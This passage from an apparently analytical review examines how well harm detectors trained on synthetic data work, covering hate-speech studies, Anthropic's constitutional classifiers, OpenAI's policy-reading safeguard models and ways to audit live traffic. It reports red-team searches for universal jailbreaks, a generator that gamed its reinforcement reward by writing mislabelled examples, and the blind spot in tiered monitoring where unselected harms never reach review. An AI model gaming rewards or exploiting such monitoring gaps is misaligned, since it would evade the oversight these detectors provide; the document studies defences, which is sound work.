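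The best detector trained on synthetic data was 75.8% accurate, compared with 81.5% for the one trained on authentic data. The paper describes these results as close, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 69.7% accurate, so synthetic data provided only about half the improvement that authentic data did. By macro-F1, 3,500 synthetic messages worked about as well as 350 authentic ones. Results also varied widely by generator. Data from GPT-4o barely helped, and a detector trained on messages from xAI's Grok 2 was only 54% accurate.

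Most of the loss seems to come from the synthetic messages rather than the synthetic labels. Replacing the human labels on authentic messages with a model's labels lowered macro-F1 by 0.035, and replacing the messages as well lowered it by another 0.065. Developers who can collect messages but can't afford to label them may therefore get better results by automating only the labelling. The gap could be larger in practice, because these generators were given the situations the test would cover. The pupils who wrote the authentic messages were also acting, so those messages may differ from real bullying.

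Synthetic data looks better when it supplements authentic data, but the comparison needs care. Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, started with 1,000 social media posts and added about 30,000 synthetic ones. They compared text from four generators with a much cheaper method, which makes new examples by swapping, inserting or deleting words or replacing them with synonyms. These are the F1 scores on hateful posts, overall and for three kinds of target, with T5 as the generator:

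| Training data | All targets | Origin | Religion | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 authentic posts | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| The same posts, repeated to make 31,000 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Authentic posts plus word edits | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Authentic posts plus T5's posts | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Authentic posts plus a mixture of both | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

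The mixture raised F1 by 10 to 14 points for the three targets. However, just repeating the original posts produced about 7 of the 10 points for origin and 9 of the 14 for religion, so part of the gain came from longer training. For every target except age, word edits beat each generator used alone. The generators added at most a few points beyond what word edits achieved.

Realistic text wasn't necessarily more useful for training detectors. One T5 setup produced posts that human annotators never judged realistic, yet it tied for the best overall F1 of any generator used alone.

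More recently, Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested GRAID, the pipeline introduced earlier for expanding small datasets. They began with 600 examples per category from each of two safety datasets and used language models to add 1,800 more. A model checked most of the additions and sent failed ones back for rewriting. Macro-F1 on the same datasets' test sets rose by 9 to 12 points. Without the checks, the gains were 1 to 5 points smaller. With one of the two classifiers, however, F1 on one category, controversial topics, fell from 0.76 to 0.70.

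Kazemi Rad and colleagues didn't compare their 1,800 synthetic examples per category with 1,800 more from the original datasets. The experiment therefore shows that synthetic data can help a developer who has only 600 examples, but not how much better off that developer would be with more authentic data.

Adding more synthetic data doesn't always improve a detector. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small detector built at Apple. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real requests to a chatbot, adding 100,000 synthetic requests to the training data raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.59, but adding a million raised it only to 0.55. Keeping only the synthetic requests that most resembled real ones raised it to 0.77, so the match to real traffic mattered more than the amount of data. Like the filters discussed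 earlier, though, a rule like this would tend to discard unfamiliar kinds of harm.

The Apple researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for examples that were difficult for the detector, then trained the detector on them. The detector's F1 on ToxicChat fell from 0.69 at the start to 0.57 after ordinary fine-tuning of the generator, and to 0.47 after two rounds of reinforcement learning. The generator had learned to write unsafe text when asked for safe text, and safe text when asked for unsafe text. These examples were difficult for the detector because their labels were wrong.

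Ordinary fine-tuning of the generator improved F1 on the other three test sets by 2 to 4 points. On one of them, released by OpenAI, F1 was still only 0.62, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier detector that Ilin and colleagues cite. They suspect that this test set contains kinds of harm that their training data didn't cover.

### Tests on other datasets

Testing a detector on a dataset it wasn't trained on can show whether it has merely learned the habits of one platform or group of annotators. Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021) used five hate speech datasets in *Fight Fire with Fire*. For each, they trained one copy of GPT-2 to imitate the hateful posts and another to imitate the rest. They then trained detectors on four datasets, with and without 240,000 synthetic posts, and tested them on the fifth.

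The paper reports average F1 gains of 7% to 32%, depending on the classifier. For one of the five test datasets, however, the scores without synthetic data are identical to those from a different experiment, in which the detectors had trained on that dataset. This is probably a copying error. Excluding that dataset, F1 still rose in all 12 remaining comparisons, from an average of 0.60 to 0.68. So synthetic data helped the detectors generalise, even though the generator was old and small.

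In another experiment, 10,000 synthetic posts modelled on the target dataset helped detectors more on average than tens of thousands of authentic posts from the other datasets. Half of the synthetic posts were meant to be hateful, whereas most of the authentic ones were harmless, so this balance may explain some of the advantage. Still, in 10 of 15 comparisons, a detector trained only on the target dataset's own authentic posts beat one trained on the other four datasets plus synthetic data.

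Wullach and colleagues think the main benefit was a wider vocabulary. The synthetic posts included hateful words that were missing from the original datasets and that GPT-2 had presumably learned from the web. A generator can therefore add coverage that a small dataset lacks.

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and much larger test. It used descriptions of imaginary speakers, more than half of them inferred from hateful posts on the forum 4chan. Eight language models then wrote monologues in which these speakers gave positive or negative views of 34 identity groups. Six automated judges voted on whether each monologue was hateful. The final training set had 67,452 examples, half of them hateful, with almost equal numbers for each group.

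The researchers trained detectors on this set and tested them on four external benchmarks. DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier that had not previously trained on hate speech, had an average F1 of 0.775. The best of four existing detectors trained on human-written text had 0.785. But language models wrote one of the benchmarks, HateBenchSet, and it covers the same 34 groups as the training data. Separating it from the other three changes the comparison:

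| Detector | Source of its hate speech training data | F1 on HateBenchSet | Average F1 on the three human-written benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | Online comments | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | Examples collected over four rounds to expose detectors' mistakes | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 13 existing datasets | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | PersonaHate | 0.89 | 0.74 |

On human-written posts, the synthetic-only detector matched LFTW-RoBERTa and scored about 3 points below Cardiff-RoBERTa. That is a strong result for a detector trained without authentic hate speech. The comparison is imperfect because the detectors use different base models, and Cardiff-RoBERTa's 13 datasets probably overlap with some of the benchmarks.

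Zhang, Yang and colleagues also report that further training on PersonaHate improved all four existing detectors by 0.5 to 4.3 points on average, mostly on HateBenchSet. On the three human-written benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2, but Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, gained almost 8 points. Similarly, OpenAI found in 2022 that synthetic data added less when a detector had already learned from plenty of human-written examples.

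Training on all 34 groups also helped with the groups that detectors handled worst. For 12 such groups, a small Qwen model's average F1 was 0.28 before training. It rose to 0.56 after training on about 2,000 examples concerning only the group being tested, and to 0.80 after training on the full set. The full set was more than 30 times larger, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference. In separate tests with the same amount of data, detectors did better when the examples came from more generators and covered more groups, although the paper's text and tables give different figures for the improvement. The group-level tests all used HateBenchSet, so they provide no evidence about groups outside the 34.

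### Anthropic's deployed classifiers

Anthropic uses detectors trained on synthetic data to guard its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which screened both users' requests and Claude's answers. Anthropic wrote rules about which content to allow and which to block, such as help with chemical weapons, and used language models to turn the rules into training examples. Even helpful-only models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, sometimes refused or wandered off topic, and the developers had to remove those outputs. The developers also warn that low-quality attack examples can make a detector worse.

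To test an early prototype, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many different prohibited questions. Nobody found one that got most of the test questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, which raised the share of real user requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and added about 24% to the cost of running the model. In a test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, it reduced their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The long human test was done on the earlier version, so its results should not be combined with the practical version's small increase in refusals.

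*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that examines each answer together with the conversation before it. A detector that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a detector that uses more. The first detector can be a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads Claude's internal activity. The probes were trained on synthetic conversations labelled by an earlier Anthropic detector, a version of the labelling loop described above. The labels were probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, so they preserved the earlier detector's uncertainty, but they could still pass on its mistakes.

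To compare designs, the developers set each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The production system refused 0.05% of Anthropic's traffic, and its developers report strong protection after another 1,700 hours of human testing.

These results are good evidence that synthetic data can produce a useful detector, but the papers' main tests don't compare it with an equivalent detector trained on authentic attacks. The human testers could invent methods after the detector was finished, so they tested it on new ways of disguising harmful requests. But the subjects of those requests came from Anthropic's existing rules, so the tests couldn't reveal a kind of harm that the rules had left out.

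### Harms that appeared later

None of these studies trained a detector on synthetic data and then tested it on a kind of harm that appeared afterwards. *PersonaHate* comes closest, with a test on New-Wave Hate, a benchmark that covers six subjects: anti-Asian hate, ageism, masks, vaccines, the US Capitol riot and the Russia-Ukraine war. Existing detectors did poorly on some of these subjects. LFTW-RoBERTa, for example, had an F1 of 0.40 on ageism.

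Zhang, Yang and colleagues then used their generators to write hateful and harmless text about the six subjects and fine-tuned three models on just 540 examples. Overall F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.70 for LFTW-RoBERTa, from 0.61 to 0.73 for Cardiff-RoBERTa and from 0.61 to 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B. The study had no comparison models trained on 540 examples about older subjects, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning about the new ones.

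The researchers named all six subjects in the prompts, and the generators were recent enough that their training data already covered those subjects. The experiment supports the narrower claim that developers can update a detector quickly and cheaply once they know which subjects to ask for.

The paper also reports that the updated Llama model beat every commercial model tested, but some of the figures for that comparison are inconsistent. For ageism, it reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 3% of the hateful posts but had an F1 of 0.35. With recall that low, F1 on hateful posts can't exceed 0.06.

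Other studies also don't show whether training on synthetic data makes detectors miss new forms of harm. *Hatevolution* included words newer than some models' training data, but it didn't isolate the effect of training on synthetic examples. Wullach and colleagues tested on posts from existing datasets without splitting them by date, as did Casula and Tonelli.

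## How can lost coverage be noticed and restored?

Before collecting new data, a developer needs to know which of the existing data are authentic. Johansson and colleagues advise recording where each batch came from. This takes little effort if developers do it from the start, and Turgeman and Tirer's calculations suggest that the benefit can be large. But data from vendors or the web often arrive without such records, and some of the text may be synthetic.

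### Detecting unlabelled synthetic text

*SynthSentry* describes a method for screening a body of text before training, without access to the model that may have written it. The method measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much each document's predictability scores differ across three small language models. These scores tend to differ less for generated text. The method combines these measures into a single distance from a reference sample that predates the widespread use of generative models.

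The rate of false alarms depends on which documents developers use to set the threshold. When the target rate was 5%, a threshold based on the 15 documents that defined the reference sample wrongly flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical text. A threshold based on a separate set of 100 documents brought the rate to between 4.4% and 6.7% for all six kinds of text.

In tests on four generators, a randomly chosen generated document scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 82% to 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But each test compared only 12 generated documents with 12 clean ones. No generator had more than 135 million parameters, so text from a current model would probably be harder to recognise. Another limitation is that most of the clean text in the false-alarm test came from templates.

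Screening is also slow. A billion tokens took 3,700 to 7,000 hours on one processor core. Running the three language models only on borderline text cut that time by 62%. Graphics processors would be faster, but the researchers had none to test.

Deleting whatever the method flags could reduce coverage. In a small experiment, the researchers mixed eight invented facts into text that was 70% synthetic, then removed the highest-scoring text and trained a model on the rest. When they removed 75% of the text, only five or six of the facts were left. The synthetic text had barely affected how well the model learned the facts, so the experiment couldn't show a benefit from removing it. Scammers and spammers reuse scripts, so a method like this might flag their authentic messages as synthetic. It seems safer to use the score to choose which batches people should inspect.

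### Finding new harms in live traffic

Suppose a new harm appears in 1 of every 100,000 messages, and reviewers read a random 10,000 messages each week. The chance that they see at least one case in a given week is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 9.5%. If they can select messages so that the harm is 50 times as common in the audit, the chance rises to 99.3%. The table also shows how long it would take to collect 30 cases, the minimum that Sangfor's system needs before it generates training data:

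| How common the harm is in the audit | Expected cases per week | Chance of at least one in a week | Average time to collect 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As common as in all traffic | 0.1 | 9.5% | 300 weeks |
| 10 times as common | 1 | 63% | 30 weeks |
| 20 times as common | 2 | 86% | 15 weeks |
| 50 times as common | 5 | 99.3% | 6 weeks |

The usual way to select messages is active learning, in which the current detector helps choose what people label next. Markov and colleagues used three streams at OpenAI: random messages, messages that the detector scored as likely to be harmful, and messages with scores near 0.5, where it was least certain.

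To test this, they trained a detector on 6,000 public examples, then ran three rounds in which it scored 500,000 real messages and they labelled about 2,000 of them. Harmful categories were 10 to 22 times as common among the messages selected for labelling as in a random sample. Threatening hate speech, for example, made up 0.03% of the random sample and 0.67% of the selected messages. A fiftyfold increase is therefore optimistic even for harms that the detector has been trained to recognise.

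Active learning can be worse than a random audit at finding a harm that the detector confidently scores as safe. Neither of the two targeted streams will select it, so reviewers can find it only in the random stream. If that stream makes up a third of the 10,000 messages, the weekly chance of seeing a case falls from 9.5% to 3.3%. Developers therefore need to keep a large random stream, even though it finds few harmful messages for its size.

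They also need ways to find harms without relying on the detector's verdict. User and customer reports are the most obvious way, but they require someone to recognise the harm and want to complain. A bank that sees gambling requests, like Sangfor's customer, is likely to do both, while someone who has become emotionally reliant on a chatbot may not.

The Sangfor system that Ming and colleagues describe also searches for unfamiliar topics. It converts each conversation into a point in a space where similar meanings are close together, then measures the point's average distance to the ten nearest training examples. It keeps the conversation if that average is larger than the same measure for 99% of the training examples, and groups similar kept conversations together. Staff review any group of at least 30 conversations and decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

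This can find harms that look like ordinary text, but even if traffic matched the training data exactly, about 10,000 of every million conversations would pass the threshold. If a harm appears in 1 of 100,000 conversations, finding a group of 30 would take about 3 million conversations, even if the search caught every case. A new scam that resembles ordinary customer service messages might not be far enough from the training data to stand out.

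### Building tests from published evidence

Research papers and incident reports can reveal harms that a company has not yet seen in its own traffic. *NodeSyn* describes a Google method for turning these sources into test questions. A model trained on 2,576 expert-written examples first divides a subject such as self-harm into three levels of increasingly specific topics. A second model searches the web for published sources on each topic and notes details such as the country and the social group affected. The system then writes questions that combine the topics with those details. Because the search supplies current information, the questions can cover events more recent than the generator's training data.

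The researchers put the questions to four chatbots and compared the rates of unsafe answers with those from two other sets of questions:

| Source of the questions | Medical advice given with no disclaimer | Harmful or risky answers about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 18–32% | 2–16% |
| Written by a model without this method | 5–9% | 2–14% |
| *NodeSyn* | 27–32% | 10–25% |

The method produced harder tests than ordinary generation did. However, the researchers didn't test it without the published sources, so it is unclear how much the sources contributed. They did test a version with only two levels of topics, which lowered the failure rate by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Harder questions also aren't necessarily more typical of what people ask. Published evidence takes time to appear, so a test built from it will miss the newest harms.

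### Expanding the first few cases

Once a developer has a few authentic cases, a generator can produce many variants, as Sangfor's did for gambling requests. Ming and colleagues report that a full update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours of work, and the team could handle only three or four new threats a month.

For a new category, the system writes equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages on the same subject, much as HaloGuard's pipeline does. A request for help with gambling might be paired with a harmless question about how to stop. Sangfor uses three language models to write the messages, partly because a single model refuses some requests.

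The system then checks whether the current detector more often misses harmful examples or flags harmless ones. A detector that has never seen a threat may call nearly everything harmless, or nearly everything harmful, so the system keeps more of the examples the detector gets wrong. When the researchers reversed this adjustment, the updated detector did worse.

Thirty cases may not include every form of a new harm. If one form accounts for 10% of cases, a random sample of 30 will miss it about 4% of the time. If it accounts for only 2%, the sample will miss it about 55% of the time. Cases from a single customer are likely to be even less varied. Generating 4,000 variants doesn't guarantee that a missing form will appear, so developers should keep adding real cases after the first update.

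A developer may be able to start with no authentic harmful cases. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, trained a system at Meta to detect misleading advertisements, which promise something that the linked web page doesn't deliver. One model summarises the advertisement and the page in text, and another judges the summaries. A third model created violations by writing altered summaries of honest advertisements that included deceptive claims. The system trained this way had an F1 of 0.936 on misleading advertisements, compared with 0.937 for a version that also trained on real ones.

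That tiny gap is less impressive than it looks. The precision and recall figures imply that about 77% of the test advertisements were misleading after weighting, so a system that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.87. An untrained model that only read the policy scored 0.92. The larger gain was on honest advertisements, where F1 rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but the training examples for those were real. The experiment shows that invented violations can be good enough to train a model on a familiar kind of deception, but it doesn't test whether a model can invent a kind that nobody has described to it.

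### Detectors that read a written policy

Another approach avoids retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that read a developer's policy along with each message and reason about whether the message breaks it. The developer covers a new harm by editing the policy. OpenAI recommends the models for emerging or changing harms, and for developers who have too few examples to train a classifier. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) later added ready-made policies.

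The hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger model was right 46% of the time and the smaller one 44%, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models they were built from. A model can score 44% on this test and still be right about most individual policies. With five policies and independent errors, for example, 85% accuracy on each would give that score.

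Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, compared accuracy and speed on categories of harm that they had held back from their own detector's training. Their detector, built at the bank Capital One, also reads policies, and can choose to reason only about difficult ones:

| Detector | Source of its rules | Macro-F1 | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Fixed categories | 0.74 | 0.8 |
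| WildGuard | Fixed categories | 0.78 | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, short reasoning | Written policy | 0.87 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, long reasoning | Written policy | 0.78 | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | Written policy | 0.87 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | Written policy | 0.88 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model | Written policy | 0.89 | 3.9 |

The detectors that read policies did better than those with fixed categories, but the best one took nearly five times as long as Llama Guard 3. Longer reasoning made gpt-oss-safeguard slower and less accurate. Gemma 4 scored highest without special training as a detector, so a developer may not need a specialised model. The test probably favoured AdaGuard, because the test's policies came from the same synthetic pipeline as AdaGuard's training data. It also didn't include new harms, because the held-back categories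 came from existing safety datasets.

A detector trained for a single policy can be more accurate than a model that reads the policy. On the four policies that Mazza and Levi used, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was 75% to 89% accurate on the human-curated tests. Their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano were 87% to 96% accurate. Versions built on a model with 3 billion parameters were 79% to 92% accurate, and matched or beat gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on every policy. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its policy-reading models.

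The two approaches work well in sequence. A developer can write a policy as soon as someone reports a new harm, use a policy-reading model for the first few days, and train a faster detector once there are enough examples. Retraining takes about a day in Sangfor's system, but Ahmed and colleagues say a policy change typically takes weeks when developers have to collect and label new data.

Running a reasoning model on every message would take too much computing power for large platforms. OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and its internal reasoning model reviews only that content. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. This arrangement brings back the blind spot of active learning, because if the small classifiers don't select a new kind of harm, the reasoning model never reviews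 it, however good its policy is. Sending the reasoning model a random sample of the remaining traffic would help.

A detector may also ignore parts of a policy and rely instead on what it learned in training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests for this by pairing the same image with policies that require different decisions. Developers could run the same check on text whenever they change a policy. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes an alternative in which developers update a library of example cases without changing the models or their instructions.

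### Testing on later and rarer cases

Developers need a time-split test to find out whether an update worked. They can set aside some of the latest confirmed cases for testing before generating variants from the rest. They can also report recall on the new harm separately, since the overall score can be high even when the model misses many of those cases.

Each rare category also needs a minimum number of test cases. If a detector catches 80% of 30 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so an apparent improvement from 70% to 80% could easily be due to chance. With 200 cases, the margin is about 6 points. Random sampling won't supply 200 cases of a rare harm, so developers have to set a quota and search until they fill it.

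Quotas help with training data too. In the fixed-budget loop described earlier, a random sample was more likely than not to miss all five original scam messages. A rule that always includes those five would remove that risk and take up only five places in the sample. Markov and colleagues used a less strict version when choosing messages to label. They weighted groups of messages by the square root of their size, so a group 100 times as large as another would get only 10 times the weight. However, quotas make rare harms look more common than they are, and a detector trained on the resulting data may raise more false alarms. Developers should measure false alarms on a random sample of traffic.

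Synthetic data can prepare a model for later cases if developers can foresee the change. Hossain and Schuckers (2026), in *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, studied a system that becomes less accurate as children grow. They used photographs taken every six months for about three years, trained on 80% of the children and tested on the rest. A generator trained on the first group's photographs supplied 3,500 synthetic faces after filtering. The error rates below are for a threshold at which the system wrongly rejects the right child as often as it wrongly accepts another:

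| Training | Error after 6 months | Error after 36 months | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.18% | 2.49% | 1.31 |
| Further training on authentic photographs | 0.73% | 1.83% | 1.10 |
| Authentic and synthetic photographs | 0.07% | 0.98% | 0.91 |

Adding synthetic faces nearly halved the error at 36 months, but most of that gain was already present at six months. The system was more accurate at every age, but its error still rose almost as fast as with authentic photographs alone. The dataset has 330 children, so the test group was probably about 66, and the results may be imprecise.

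Hossain and Schuckers attribute the improvement to synthetic faces that show more of how children's faces change as they grow, while preserving each child's identity. But they discarded synthetic faces that closely matched a real photograph, so it isn't clear how well the remaining ones preserved identity. They have not yet compared the method with simpler ways of varying photographs.

A generator could prepare a detector for new forms of harm that are predictable from past examples. Children's faces change in broadly similar ways, so photographs of some children contain information about how others will grow. Some harms may be similarly predictable, such as scams that return every tax season with new dates and company names. Past messages contain much less information about a slur that nobody has coined yet.

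### Privacy, law and the people who review harm

Most of these remedies require a person or program to read people's messages. Markov and colleagues masked personal information before selecting messages for labelling. They could not release their test set of real traffic for privacy and legal reasons, so outsiders couldn't check how well the detector worked on it. If a company encrypts messages so that it can't read them, it has to rely mainly on user reports and account activity, which Levy and Robinson consider ambiguous.

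Synthetic data reduce the privacy problem but don't remove it. Hossain and Schuckers had parental consent and ethics approval, and they used a commercial face-matching program to find synthetic faces that were too close to a real child's. They plan to publish the exact criteria for this filter in later work, and until then it is hard to judge how well it protects the children in the dataset.

A commercial developer can't legally collect 30 new cases of child sexual abuse images, generate variants or fill a test quota. An authorised agency would have to do that work or test the developer's detector.

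Targeted audits also expose reviewers to more harmful content. About 40% of the messages that active learning selected at OpenAI were harmful, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. A reviewer who labelled 2,000 selected messages would read about 800 harmful ones, compared with about 70 in a random sample of the same size. Spence and DeMarco found more distress among moderators who saw distressing content every day, so a method that finds harm efficiently could make the job more distressing. *NodeSyn* suggests that generating test cases may spare people from writing traumatic scenarios. Someone still has to read the first authentic cases and check a sample of the generated ones, but developers can limit each person's exposure by dividing that work among more reviewers.
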